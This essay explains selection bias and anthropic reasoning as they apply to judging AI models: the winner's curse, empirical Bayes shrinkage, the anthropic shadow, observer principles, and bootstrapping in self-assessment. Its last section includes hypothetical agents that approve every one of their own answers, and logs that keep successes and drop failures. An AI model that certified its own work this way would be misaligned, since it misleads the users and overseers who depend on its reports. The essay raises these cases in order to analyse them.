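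Yekutieli (2012), in *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters*, calls a quality "random" if selection acts on the quality and the data together, and "fixed" if selection acts only on the data while the quality stays the same. In one example, students' abilities and the noise in their test scores both have a variance of 1, and colleges admit students who score above 0. A professor who meets an admitted student with a score of 1 should estimate an ability of 0.5. A schoolteacher assesses students of every ability but uses only scores above 0, as if each student retook the test until they scored above 0. For the same score of 1, the teacher should estimate an ability of about 0.1.

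Yekutieli also cites a review of 25 links between genes and diseases. For each link, several studies measured the same quantity, the strength of the link. In 24 of the 25 cases, the first positive report gave a larger estimate than the combined estimate from the other studies.

It isn't always obvious which description fits. Yekutieli argues that the effects of Senn's compounds are fixed, because a compound's effect doesn't change, and that even independent compounds therefore need a correction. For two compounds that score 0 and 2, the correction lowers the winner's expected effect from 0.40 to 0.16. The lower figure would be right if the laboratory had retested the same two compounds until the second one won, but 0.40 is right if it ran one trial and reported the winner. A compound's effect is constant in both cases, so the right figure depends on what the laboratory would have done if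 the result had been different.

### The case for always correcting

Frequentist statisticians judge a method by how often it would be right over many repetitions, whatever the true value is. If a developer reports only good results, a frequentist wants the method to be reliable among those results. *Bayesian Selective Inference* (Rasines and Young, 2020) shows that an uncorrected Bayesian analysis can fail this standard even if its prior is correct.

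In Rasines and Young's example, true skill has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the noise variance is 0.2, and only candidates who score above 0 pass. A candidate whose skill is −0.5 has a 13% chance of passing. Without selection, the Bayesian's 90% interval would contain that candidate's true skill 92% of the time, but when the candidate passes, this falls to about 57%. To protect such candidates from overestimation, Rasines and Young divide the usual Bayesian result for each possible skill by the probability that a candidate with that skill would pass, which gives more weight to skills that rarely pass. Yekutieli uses the same calculation for fixed qualities.

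The Bayesian reply is that weak candidates seldom pass. Across all the candidates that pass, the uncorrected 90% intervals contain the true value 90% of the time. This average is what matters to a user who meets a deployed agent, because the user doesn't know the agent's true skill. Correcting for selection here would make the agent too pessimistic on average, just as a professor who used the schoolteacher's estimate of 0.1 would underrate the students.

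However, the reply works only if the prior is right. Yekutieli simulated 100,000 quantities and selected the 932 with the most extreme measurements. With the correct prior, 95% intervals contained the true value for 95.3% of the selected quantities. With a flat prior, which treats all values as equally plausible, they contained it for 95.1% of all quantities but only 65.4% of the selected ones. A flat prior applies no shrinkage, so a model that chooses one because it knows nothing about its rivals in effect assumes that luck played no part in its selection.

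In a comment under Senn's 2013 article, Dawid similarly warned that selection can make a Bayesian's conclusions far more sensitive to the prior. Collecting more data may not reduce this sensitivity as it usually does. *Local asymptotics of selection models with applications in Bayesian selective inference* (2023) shows that the usual agreement between Bayesian and frequentist answers in large samples no longer holds under selection.

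### Estimating the prior from the other scores

A developer with many candidates can estimate the prior from their scores, an approach called *empirical Bayes*. Suppose 16 agents each take a 320-task test, their scores average 80%, and the variance of the scores is 14 squared percentage points. With success rates near 80%, chance contributes about 5 of the 14 on a test of that length, and differences in skill contribute the other 9, or 64%. An agent that scored 87% has an expected success rate of 80 + 0.64 × 7, or 84.5%.

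The method needs plenty of data. With 16 candidates, the estimated variance of the scores has a standard error of about 37%. On the 320-task test, the estimated skill variance is therefore 9, give or take 5. On a 20-task test, where the noise variance is about 80, the estimate would be 9, give or take 32, which is useless. The statistician Bradley Efron notes that empirical Bayes needs large numbers of parallel cases to be effective.

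With enough cases, a developer doesn't have to assume that skill follows a normal distribution. Efron (2011), in *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias*, studied a correction that needs only the distribution of the scores and the size of the noise. If f(x) is the density of scores at x, and the noise is normal with variance e², then

expected skill = x + e² × (slope of log f at x)

The formula follows from the definition of the density f(x), which averages the noise density at x − μ over all possible skills μ. The slope of a normal noise density equals the density times (μ − x) / e². Averaging this over μ gives the slope of f, which is f(x) × (expected skill − x) / e². Dividing by f(x) gives the slope of log f, and solving for the expected skill gives the formula.

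Above the most common score, f slopes downwards, so more candidates score just below x than just above it. A candidate that scores x is therefore more likely to have had good luck than bad luck, and the formula gives a skill estimate below x. In the example with known skill and noise variances of 1, the slope of log f at 2.5 is −1.25, which again gives an expected skill of 1.25.

Other distributions require different corrections. *Selective Inference*, a set of lecture notes by García Rasines, presents an example from Efron with 5,000 true values that follow an exponential distribution, which has a long tail of high values. With a noise variance of 1, the formula subtracts about 1 from any high score, whether the score is 5 or 8. Assuming a normal distribution with the same mean and variance would subtract 2 from the score of 5 and 3.5 from the score of 8, underrating the truly exceptional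 cases.

The standard formula assumes that every score is equally noisy. Banerjee, Fu and colleagues (2020), in *Nonparametric Empirical Bayes Estimation on Heterogeneous Data*, point out that the formula can't remove the selection bias when noise varies, as it would if some candidates took longer tests than others. They developed a version that also estimates each case's noise. Empirical Bayes also has the same limits as Dawid's result. García Rasines and Young (2022), in *Empirical Bayes and Selective Inference*, warn that the method protects against selection only when selection acts on the true values as well as the data, so it wouldn't correct for retesting one model until it did well.

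### When the model knows neither the prior nor the number

A deployed model rarely has access to the rejected candidates' scores. If it bases its prior on the published results of similar models instead, most of those results will also come from models that were selected for success. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) makes a related point about online experiments, where an estimate based only on the experiments that passed the launch criteria needs a correction for selection. A better prior would come from models' results on fresh tasks, including the results of models that did badly.

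The model can treat the number of candidates as unknown. In the example with an unknown recipe, suppose it starts by considering 1, 16 and 100 candidates equally likely. A winning score of 2.5 is typical for 16 candidates, somewhat low for 100, and high for one. After updating on the score with Bayes' rule, the model assigns 13% to one candidate, 50% to 16 and 37% to 100. Weighting the three skill estimates by these probabilities gives an expected skill of 1.17. Even if the model is badly wrong about the number, its estimate will be between 0.87 and 1.67. Taking the score at face value would give 2.5, so in this example shrinking the score at all matters more than knowing the number of candidates.

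A model may also not know whether its developer tried different candidates or retested the same one. Rasines and Young recommend the corrected calculation in such cases. This is cautious, but the model will underrate itself if the developer did try different candidates. The model could instead average the two estimates, weighting each by the probability that it applies. The developer can remove this uncertainty by recording the number of candidates and test runs and giving the model that record with its score.

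## What a model can infer from having survived

A deployed model can tell, without looking anything up, that its developer decided to release it. The developer presumably had standards, but this is less reassuring than it seems because rejected candidates are never deployed. Any deployed model that considers its record will find that it passed, however poor the training recipe that produced it.

Selection can make evidence worthless. In *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom (2002) borrows an example from the astronomer Arthur Eddington, in which someone catches a hundred fish, all longer than six inches. This suggests that the pond has no small fish, unless the net can't catch them.

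An observation selection effect occurs when we can only observe evidence that is compatible with our own existence. The evolution of intelligent life on Earth doesn't show that such life evolves easily, because even if it is very rare, anyone who asks will live on a planet where it happened. Bostrom imagines contacting every intelligent species in the cosmos by telepathy. All of them would report that life evolved on their planets too, but we would learn nothing about how easily it evolves unless we knew how many species had replied and how many planets there were. Our existence is still evidence against the hypothesis that life is so improbable that it probably wouldn't have evolved anywhere.

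The philosopher John Leslie's firing squad thought experiment seems to support the opposite conclusion. A prisoner hears every marksman fire and finds he is still alive. Although he couldn't have observed his own death, he would be foolish not to suspect that they meant to miss.

Bostrom retells a version by Peter van Inwagen with numbers. You must draw one of 1,048,576 straws, and you will die instantly unless you draw the shortest. You draw it. If you had thought there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that a friend had rigged the draw, drawing the shortest straw raises the odds of rigging from 1:999 to about 1,050:1.

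The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fine-Tuning* describes an argument by Elliott Sober that would block this inference. Sober discusses whether a universe suited to life is evidence of a designer, and treats our existence as already given. If the prisoner's survival were also taken as given, it would have a probability of 1 whether or not the marksmen meant to miss, so he could infer nothing from it about their intent. Jonathan Weisberg replies that the selection effect establishes only that if the prisoner observes anything, he has survived. The prisoner can accept this and still treat his survival as new information. Kotzen (2012), in *Selection Biases in Likelihood Arguments*, also rejects Sober's conclusion, and proposes treating facts about how evidence was collected as part of the evidence.

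*Leslie's Firing Squad Can't Save The Fine-Tuning Argument* points out that a bystander should draw the same conclusion as the prisoner. Both focus on this prisoner because the squad was aiming at him, not because they searched a list of executions for someone who had lived. A deployed model could resemble the prisoner or a survivor found by searching the list, depending on how its developer came to deploy it.

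### The anthropic shadow

The main debate about survival as evidence concerns natural disasters. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that Earth's history makes the worst disasters look rarer than they are, because nobody is left to study the history of a planet that suffered a fatal one. The "shadow" is the set of possible histories that no observer could find in their own past.

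Their simplest model has a single possible catastrophe, such as a supervolcanic eruption. It happens with probability P, and humanity survives it with probability Q. Take P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1, and imagine 100 planets. Fifty have no eruption. The other 50 have one, and five of those keep their inhabitants. Of the 55 planets with anyone left, five have an eruption in their past, which is one in 11. The true probability is 5.5 times as high. In general,

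true probability / probability among survivors = (1 − P + PQ) / Q

This ratio grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have "no confidence" in the historical record as a guide to the probability of any event that would certainly wipe out humanity. By the same argument, a model could infer nothing from its clean safety record if its developer would have discarded the model after any disaster.

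### Why the shadow cancels out

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that survivors can still treat the rate of eruptions they observe as a fair estimate of the true rate. Thomas accepts that survivors will find fewer eruptions in their past than the true rate would suggest. But their survival is also evidence that eruptions are rare, and Thomas shows that the two effects cancel.

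Suppose a planet's inhabitants have survived one eruption in a history of 11 periods, and each eruption has a 90% chance of being fatal. The table compares a true rate of one eruption every two periods with a rate of one every 11.

| Evidence | Probability if the rate is 1/2 | Probability if the rate is 1/11 | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fatal eruption in 11 periods | 0.0014 | 0.39 | 281 to 1 for the lower rate |
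| Exactly one eruption, given that none was fatal | 0.39 | 0.099 | 3.9 to 1 for the higher rate |
| Both together | 0.0005 | 0.039 | 72 to 1 for the lower rate |

The second row is the anthropic shadow. Someone who looked only at that row would think the record favored the higher rate. Thomas calls this base-rate neglect because it ignores how strongly survival had already favored the lower rate. The combined ratio of 72 to 1 is the same ratio a person would get from a coin that landed heads once in 11 flips, with no survival involved.

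The match is exact because the danger of an eruption doesn't depend on how common eruptions are. Once we know there was one eruption, the chance that everyone survived it is 10% under either rate. Thomas illustrates this with a man who flips a coin to estimate its bias while his dog watches. The dog sometimes barks when it sees heads. If the man already knows how many heads there were, he learns nothing more about the coin from the dog's silence.

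The figure of 5.5 is therefore correct for predicting what survivors will find, given the true rate. If the true rate is one half, they should expect to find a rate of about 1/11. But it doesn't follow that survivors who find 1/11 should believe the true rate is one half. Ćirković and colleagues may not have intended that inference, since Thomas admits to finding their exact position hard to determine.

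The man with the coin would have been there whatever happened, but people on Earth wouldn't. To test whether this matters, Thomas imagines Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who lives on Mars, where extinction is impossible. Only Jill could have discovered that Earth had suffered a fatal eruption. But suppose they know all the same facts about both planets, and differ only in that one knows "I am Jack" and the other knows "I am Jill". Someone with only their shared knowledge should think they are equally likely to be Jack or Jill, whatever the eruption rate. Learning which one they are therefore gives them no evidence about eruptions, so Jack should agree with Jill.

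Thomas finds a similar error in a 2019 estimate of humanity's extinction risk by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall. Our species has survived for about 200,000 years, which favors an annual extinction risk of 1 in 100 million over one of 7 in 100,000 by about a million to one. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues worried that this evidence might be biased, since a species may need a long time to develop anyone who can estimate its risk. If that always took 200,000 years, our survival would provide no evidence about the risk under their adjusted calculation. Thomas replies that the adjustment assumes humans survived long enough to become observers, and that this survival is most of the evidence.

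### Two studies of centenarians

Survivorship bias can still arise, as it does in an example from Thomas. David finds ten people aged 100 who eat a Mediterranean diet and notes that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. This is almost no evidence about the diet, because he looked for centenarians and would probably have found some even if the diet were unhealthy. If he had picked ten young people on the diet at random, and all of them had reached 100, he would have good evidence for it.

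The fishing net story also has a second version, in which the net's maker designed it to catch every fish in this pond. Its large holes are then evidence that the pond has no small fish, even though the net couldn't have caught any. The two stories in each pair have the same filter but differ in whether the survivors' presence depended on the thing we want to know about.

Developers can run either of David's studies. Suppose a developer trains 20 candidates with one recipe, which before testing is equally likely to be sound or unsound. Each candidate independently passes the release tests with probability 0.8 if the recipe is sound and 0.1 if it is unsound.

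An auditor names candidate 7 in advance, and it passes. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.1, or 8 to 1, so the probability that the recipe is sound rises from 50% to 89%.

Now suppose the developer deploys only one candidate, chosen at random from those that pass. A sound recipe is almost certain to produce at least one that passes. An unsound recipe does so 88% of the time, since all 20 candidates fail with probability 0.9²⁰, or 12%. The likelihood ratio in favor of a sound recipe is therefore only 1 / 0.88, or 1.14 to 1, so being deployed raises the probability that the recipe is sound from 50% to 53%.

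The deployed model can't treat passing the tests as evidence of the full 8 to 1 for a sound recipe, because it must also account for the developer picking it from among the candidates that passed. A sound recipe would have left about 16 candidates competing for one place, and an unsound recipe about two. Being picked therefore favors an unsound recipe by 7 to 1, which cancels nearly all of the evidence from passing. Learning its candidate number doesn't change this, because each candidate's chance of being deployed is 5% under a sound recipe and 4.4% under an unsound one.

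The number of candidates matters here because the quality of the shared recipe is unknown, as it was in the exceptions to Dawid's result. A lone candidate that passes gets the full 8 to 1, one of five gets at most 2.4 to 1, and one of 100 gets practically no information.

### When every passing candidate goes into service

The calculation is more controversial if the developer deploys every candidate that passes. The auditor who named candidate 7 still has evidence of 8 to 1. Someone who hears only that the developer deployed at least one model has evidence of 1.14 to 1. Philosophers disagree about which of these two people a deployed model resembles, and most of the disagreement is between two principles.

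Under the *self-sampling assumption*, you reason as if you were a random member of your *reference class*, the group of observers who count as relevantly like you. An observer here is anything that can consider the question, so using the assumption doesn't require deciding whether models are conscious. In *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, Burock (2025) argues that the same calculations also work for things that aren't observers, such as green balls.

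Leslie's emerald thought experiment is a standard argument for self-sampling. An experimenter gives emeralds to three people in one century and to 5,000 people in a later one. You have an emerald but don't know which century you are in. It seems sensible to bet on the later one, and if everyone with an emerald did so, 5,000 of the 5,003 would win.

The *self-indication assumption* treats your existence as evidence too. It favors each hypothesis in proportion to the number of observers in your situation it predicts. This changes nothing in the emerald case, because both groups certainly exist. The two principles give different answers when the number of observers depends on which hypothesis is true, as it does here. A sound recipe puts an average of 16 models into service and an unsound one puts two, so self-indication favors soundness by 8 to 1.

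Self-sampling among deployed models gives a different answer. Every model in that class finds that it was deployed, so the finding is equally probable under either recipe if the class has any members. The only remaining difference is the 12% chance that an unsound recipe would have produced no deployed models, so the ratio is again 1.14 to 1.

The answer changes if the reference class includes the rejected candidates, since they also ran during testing and could have considered the question then. A candidate chosen at random from all 20 passes with probability 0.8 under one hypothesis and 0.1 under the other, which brings the ratio back to 8 to 1.

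| Principle | One passing candidate deployed | All passing candidates deployed |
|---|---|---|
| Self-indication | 1.14 to 1 | 8 to 1 |
| Self-sampling among deployed models | 1.14 to 1 | 1.14 to 1 |
| Self-sampling among all 20 candidates | 1.14 to 1 | 8 to 1 |

One advantage of self-indication is that it leads the model to the same confidence in the recipe as the auditor. Suppose the auditor tells candidate 7 the recipe's possible pass rates, the number named in advance, and the result. The two then know the same facts, but under self-sampling among deployed models the auditor should be 89% confident in the recipe and the model only 53%. Thomas's argument about Jack and Jill suggests that they should agree. Thomas doesn't rely on self-indication for this, and prefers to match one's confidence to known chances in ordinary situations, without first settling what someone with no idea who they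 are should believe.

The usual objection to self-indication is Bostrom's presumptuous philosopher. In Burock's short version, scientists have two equally well-supported theories of the universe. One implies a trillion observers and the other a trillion trillion. A philosopher announces that, because we exist, the second is a trillion times more likely and the scientists can stop working.

A model could be presumptuous in the same way. Suppose two recipes have equal pass rates, but a developer using the second would have trained ten times as many candidates. A model that didn't know which recipe produced it would favor the second by 10 to 1, although the test results give no reason to. It is also hard to decide what to count as an observer, because one deployed model runs in many conversations at once. If a sound model would attract five times as many users, counting each conversation would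 multiply the odds that the model is sound by five.

Burock thinks that such puzzles arise because nobody has specified how the observer was selected. Suppose a forest has one wolf pack, of either five or ten wolves, and a guide is certain to show you a wolf. Seeing the wolf gives you no evidence about the size of the pack. If the forest instead has one pack of each size and you spot a wolf at random, it is twice as likely to belong to the larger pack.

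The second forest is often the better comparison for AI models, because many developers exist and their recipes vary. If 1,000 developers, half with sound recipes and half with unsound ones, each train 20 candidates and deploy all that pass, they will deploy about 8,000 models from sound recipes and 1,000 from unsound ones. A deployed model that assigns an 89% probability to having come from a sound recipe will be well calibrated. Self-sampling gives the same answer if its reference class includes every developer's models, because both kinds of recipe actually exist in this case. If each developer deploys only one passing model, there will be 500 from sound recipes and about 439 from unsound ones, so the calibrated probability is 53%.

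A model's calibration therefore depends less on which principle it uses than on the developer's deployment policy. The principles still conflict when the question is about something all existing models share, such as a flaw in a method that every developer uses, because there is then no mixed population to count.

### "Why this one?"

A model would be mistaken to infer, from having passed very hard tests, that its developer must have rejected many other candidates. Ian Hacking called a similar mistake the *inverse gambler's fallacy*. A gambler walks into a room, sees someone roll a double six, and concludes that there have probably been many rolls that night. But the chance that this roll would be a double six was 1 in 36 however many came before it.

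Roger White made the same objection to physicists and philosophers who infer from our universe's suitability for life that many universes exist. Other universes would make it more likely that some universe supports life, but not that this one does. Friederich (2019) explains that the objection assumes universes neither influence one another nor have a common cause.

Many philosophers reject the comparison with the gambler, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. P. J. McGrath pointed out that the gambler could have seen any roll, whereas we couldn't have found ourselves in a lifeless universe. A better comparison is a gambler who waits outside until someone rolls a double six. When the door opens, that gambler does have reason to think there have been many rolls. White answered that we weren't disembodied spirits waiting for a suitable universe.

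*Why the Multiverse Can't Explain Fine-Tuning* (2022) supports White with a case that resembles a deployed model's. Jane exists only because an IVF doctor rolled dice to decide whether to fertilize an egg and got five sixes. She couldn't have observed any other result. She would still be mistaken to infer that many other doctors have been rolling dice, since their rolls wouldn't have made her own doctor's sixes any more likely. Goff (2024) also defends the charge of fallacy in *Is the fine-tuning evidence for a multiverse?*

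Bostrom objects that White has to treat our universe as special. White accepts that "some universe supports life" is evidence for many universes, but denies that "this universe supports life" is. So once we know that some universe supports life, learning that it is ours must count against there being many, while learning that it is another would count in favor. Bostrom sees no reason for this difference. But there would be one if our universe was bound to exist and the others exist only if there are many, because learning that another universe supports life would then prove that there is more than one.

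A developer can check its training log to see how many candidate models it trained, whereas nobody can check which universes were bound to exist. Suppose the developer trained either one candidate or 20, each with an independent 10% chance of passing, and deployed one that passed. The chance that at least one passes is 10% with a single candidate and 88% with 20. A model that knows only that it was deployed therefore has evidence favoring 20 candidates over one by 8.8 to 1, as McGrath's gambler would.

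If the model then learns that it was the first candidate, the evidence reverses and favors a single candidate by 2.3 to 1. The first candidate would have existed in either case, but its chance of being deployed was 10% if it was alone and 4.4% if it had to compete with 19 others. If the developer deploys every candidate that passes, the first candidate's chance is 10% either way, and White is right that its success is not evidence about whether there were others.

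Hacking and White both insist on using the most specific description of the evidence. When the developer deploys only one model, that description is "candidate 7 passed and the developer picked it," which favors a sound recipe by 1.14 to 1. Their rule therefore doesn't support the more flattering ratio of 8 to 1, which comes from using only the fact that candidate 7 passed.

The debate about many universes is still open. Isaacs, Hawthorne and Russell showed in 2022 that a wide class of methods for reasoning about one's own place in the world all yield some evidence for many universes. Friederich has suggested that the question may have no determinate answer.

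### A record with no disasters

Suppose a developer runs each candidate model on 3,000 test tasks and discards any that causes a disaster, such as deleting a customer's data. Any model the developer deploys will therefore have a clean record. Candidates from a safe training recipe cause a disaster on one task in 10,000, and those from a risky recipe on one in 1,000. A candidate from the safe recipe gets through the tests with probability 0.74, and one from the risky recipe with probability 0.05.

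If the developer trained only this candidate, its clean record favors the safe recipe by 15 to 1. It doesn't matter that a disaster would have removed the model, just as it didn't matter for Jack that an eruption could have prevented his existence. If the developer trained 20 candidates and deployed one of the clean ones, the ratio is only 1.6 to 1. With 100 candidates, even the risky recipe would almost certainly have produced a clean one, so the record is practically no evidence about the recipe. The "no confidence" verdict of Ćirković and colleagues is about right for a model picked from 100 candidates, but not for one that was the only candidate.

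Less serious incidents can also produce a misleading record. Suppose, using the numbers from the eruption table, that the tests run for 11 rounds and the developer discards a candidate after 90% of incidents, so some candidates survive one. The deployed model's log shows one incident in 11 rounds. If the developer chose the candidate in advance, the log favors an incident rate of 1/11 over a rate of 1/2 by 72 to 1. But suppose the developer tried so many candidates that one was almost certain to survive under either rate, and deployed a survivor at random. Survival is then no longer evidence about the rate, so only the second row of the table applies, and the same log favors the higher rate by 3.9 to 1. The anthropic shadow is real for this model, and its true incident rate is probably much higher than its log suggests.

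Experience after deployment is usually better evidence, because the developer has already chosen the model by then. If the model completes another 3,000 tasks in service without a disaster, that favors the safe recipe by a further 15 to 1. The ratio is the same even if the developer would have replaced the model with another from the same recipe after a disaster. The model in service would then always have a clean record, but under the risky recipe that record would rarely reach 3,000 tasks. The evidence weakens again if someone picks the longest clean record from many deployed models.

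Evidence that doesn't depend on survival avoids the problem. Ćirković and colleagues note that astronomers now estimate the danger from asteroids mainly by searching for the asteroids themselves, instead of counting craters on Earth. For a model, the equivalent is the record of discarded candidates. Of 20 candidates, the developer would expect to discard about five under the safe recipe and 19 under the risky one. The deployed model would learn far more from the number discarded than from its own clean record.

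Even with no discount for selection, a clean record is weak evidence about the rate of very rare disasters. A model is only 1.3 times as likely to complete 3,000 tasks safely if its disaster rate is one in 100,000 tasks as it is if the rate is one in 10,000. At a million tasks a day, the lower rate would mean about ten disasters a day and the higher rate about 100.

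## Whether a model can certify its own reliability

Suppose nobody else grades an agent's work. After each of 20 tasks, the agent checks its own answer, judges it correct, and logs that verdict. Training produced both the agent's skill at the tasks and its judgement of the answers, so the two may share mistakes. If the agent wrongly believes that a customer writes the day before the month, it will misread the customer's dates and then mark its answers correct.

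Outside scores don't entirely remove the difficulty, because the agent still uses its own judgement to interpret them, for example when deciding whether a new task resembles the old ones. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether anyone can use a source of beliefs to show that the same source is reliable.

### The driver and the fuel gauge

The best-known example comes from Jonathan Vogel, and Titelbaum's *Tell Me You Love Me* sets out its steps. Roxanne believes whatever her car's fuel gauge shows. The gauge is accurate, but she has never checked it. When she sees that it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full. She combines the two beliefs and notes that the gauge was right on this occasion. After doing this for many days with different readings, she has a long list of correct readings and no errors. She concludes that the gauge is reliable, without ever having looked in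 the tank.

Vogel was arguing against reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Roxanne's eyesight and her gauge are both reliable, so reliabilism makes each of her daily beliefs justified, and her conclusion seems to follow by ordinary reasoning. Vogel called this *bootstrapping* and took it to refute the theory. Titelbaum points out that Roxanne wouldn't need many days of readings if she knew the gauge was either always right or always wrong, because she could then "establish" its reliability with a single glance.

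Stewart Cohen showed in 2002 that other theories have the same problem. He called it the problem of *easy knowledge*, and it arises for theories that let a source give us knowledge before we know the source is reliable. McBride (2017), in *First Reflections on the Problem of Easy Knowledge*, discusses Cohen's example of a father and son shopping for a red table. The son worries that the table in front of them is a white one under red lights. The father replies that it looks red, so it is red, so it isn't a white table under red lights. The son should be no less worried, since a white table under red lights would look red too.

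### Alston on circular arguments

Alston's *Epistemic Circularity* (1986) examines the same kind of reasoning about the senses. You believe there is a goldfinch outside the window, and I look and confirm it. If we check many such beliefs and 97% turn out true, we seem to have good evidence that the senses are reliable. But I used my senses to do the checking. A camera wouldn't help, because someone would have to look at the photograph.

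Anyone who accepts the premises of this argument is already relying on its conclusion in practice. Alston calls this *epistemic circularity*, which differs from the usual kind because the conclusion isn't one of the premises. He thinks it may be unavoidable for our most basic sources of belief, such as perception, memory and reasoning.

Alston nevertheless argues that a circular argument can justify its conclusion. Suppose a perceptual belief is justified whenever it arises from experience in the normal way and nothing counts against it. I can then be justified in believing that I see the goldfinch without first proving that my eyes are reliable, and the argument can pass this justification on to its conclusion. However, it can't persuade anyone who truly doubts the senses, because they will doubt the premises too.

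The argument also can't separate good sources from bad ones. In a later passage quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, Alston concedes that a crystal-ball gazer could use the same argument. If the ball is reliable, the gazer can use it to confirm its own record. Similarly, even if the agent's log of 20 self-approved answers could justify confidence when the agent is reliable, a user can't tell from the log whether it is.

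### Independent evidence or default trust

One reply is that Roxanne can learn nothing from the gauge until she has an independent reason to trust it. This rule blocks bootstrapping, but it leads to skepticism if it applies to every source. She would need a reason to trust the second source, then the third, and would eventually run out of sources or return to one she had already used.

Another reply is to allow some trust by default. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid took it as a first principle that our faculties are reliable, though he also thought it ridiculous to try to find out whether a man is honest by asking him. Crispin Wright argues that we are entitled to take the reliability of perception for granted, because no inquiry could begin otherwise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this may show only that trust is practical, not that the faculties are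 reliable.

Default trust is also hard to extend to an agent's opinion of its own work. An agent has to trust its ability to read and reason to do anything at all, but it doesn't have to assume that its finished answers are correct, because someone can usually check them.

### Tests that could not have failed

Titelbaum offers a third reply, which doesn't require proof that every source is reliable. On his view, an investigation that couldn't have counted against a claim can't support it either. He calls an investigation "no-lose" if the investigator starts without justification for the claim, knows that the investigation won't justify denying it, and knows that it will justify the claim if the claim is true. He argues that a correct theory of justification shouldn't allow such investigations.

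His example is a king who wants to know whether a visiting jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to describe his conquests, truthfully if he has had any and with convincing inventions if he hasn't. The jester talks all evening, and every story happens to be true. The king has still learned nothing, because he had arranged to hear such stories either way.

Likelihood ratios lead to the same conclusion, and they also cover self-checks that fail only sometimes. In a hypothetical example, a strong agent gets 90% of tasks right and a weak one gets 50%. The table shows what 20 approvals on 20 independent tasks imply.

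| Who approves the answers | Approval rate, strong agent | Approval rate, weak agent | What 20 approvals favor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who sees the true outcomes | 90% | 50% | The strong agent, by 127,000 to 1 |
| A checker that approves 95% of right answers and 75% of wrong ones | 93% | 85% | The strong agent, by 6 to 1 |
| A checker that approves everything | 100% | 100% | Neither |
| The agent itself, if strong agents check as in the second row and weak ones approve everything | 93% | 100% | The weak agent, by 4.3 to 1 |

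In the last row, a log with no rejected answers is evidence of a weak agent, because a strong agent would have rejected at least one of its answers 77% of the time, while a weak one never rejects any. An agent that sometimes finds fault with its own work may therefore deserve more trust than one that never does.

Like the agent that approves everything, the prisoner in the firing squad example couldn't have observed a bad result. But he could have died, whereas the agent would have produced the same log however badly it did. Titelbaum's rule also doesn't apply to the prisoner, because it covers only investigators who know they will keep all their relevant evidence.

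That restriction also excludes people who will forget something. A person might have evidence for a claim and a good reason to distrust it, and later remember only the evidence. Software that saves an agent's successes and drops its failures puts the agent in the same position. The agent can correct for this only if the saved record also includes how the software chose what to save.

Some self-checks can catch random errors but miss consistent ones. Alvin Goldman observed that if our eyesight made random errors, we would notice because it would produce many contradictory beliefs, but we wouldn't notice if it were wrong in a consistent way. Likewise, an agent can answer the same question ten times in separate conversations and compare the results. The answers will probably disagree if it is guessing among many possibilities, but they may agree perfectly if it has misunderstood the question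 in the same way each time.

### Learning where a judgement came from

A model that knows how training works might conclude that it shouldn't trust its judgement at all, because rewards shaped that judgement. People can have a similar worry about their upbringing. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen studied at Oxford, and later realized that philosophers of his generation who studied there tended to accept a distinction about language that those who studied at Harvard tended to reject. Both groups knew the same arguments. He had no reason to think Oxford was better at finding the truth, and he was disturbed to think that he held his view because he had studied there.

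Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, argues that discovering an irrelevant influence on a belief should lower our confidence in it only when the discovery gives us good reason to think we are mistaken. Suppose you read data about pet therapy and conclude that it works. The experimenter then tells you that she used subliminal images to push half of the participants towards that conclusion. You can't dismiss this by rereading the data and deciding that you were in the other half, because the images may have distorted how you read data. The experimenter, who also finds the data convincing, can keep believing that pet therapy works. She knows that someone might have manipulated her too, but she has no evidence that anyone did.

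White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, is more doubtful that the origin of a belief matters in itself. According to Vavova, White thinks a belief's origin troubles us only because of something else, such as disagreement among intelligent people. Vavova replies that if a dictator had brainwashed everybody, nobody would disagree, but each person who found out would still have reason to worry. The reply matters for language models because models trained in similar ways may agree due to a shared bias.

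White also warns against demanding independent proof that we are reliable, since this would lead to general skepticism. Vavova agrees, and argues that we must revise a belief if we have independent reason to think we are wrong, but needn't abandon it merely because we lack independent reason to think we are right. A reason is independent if it doesn't rest on the belief in question or on the arguments for it.

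By this standard, a model should distrust a judgement when it has specific evidence of error, not just because training produced it. Suppose a model is 90% confident in an answer, then learns there is a 30% chance that its training used a faulty grader for such questions. If answers it considers 90% likely are right only half the time after training with a faulty grader, its confidence should fall to 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 50%, or 78%. Rereading the answer and finding it convincing wouldn't justify going back to 90%, especially as models tend to be more confident in an answer when a prompt presents it as their own.

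The winner's curse is also an independent reason for doubt, because it follows from how the developer chose the model, regardless of how the model rates its own work. Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, argues that in less clear cases, learning about an irrelevant influence on a belief can be a reason to investigate further without being a reason to give up the belief. An agent could investigate by running a test before it submits an answer.

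### When selection tracks truth

Evolution selected human judgement, and some philosophers argue that it favored useful beliefs, whether or not they were true. Wilkins and Griffiths, in *Evolutionary debunking arguments in three domains*, reply that truth is often what makes a belief useful. They compare this with frogs that signal by waving a leg. Biologists can ask whether selection favored the signal because it is quiet or because it works in noisy places. But it makes no sense to ask whether selection favored it for working in noisy places or for increasing the frogs' reproductive success, because working in noisy places is how it increased their reproductive success. Similarly, beliefs about food and predators can increase reproductive success because they are true.

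Evolution can favor imperfect judgement. The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its oxygen, so a rule that is usually right can be better than one that is always right but takes much more energy to apply. Animals also have to balance different kinds of mistake. If missing a predator is worse than fleeing from nothing, selection will favor an animal that sometimes sees predators where there are none.

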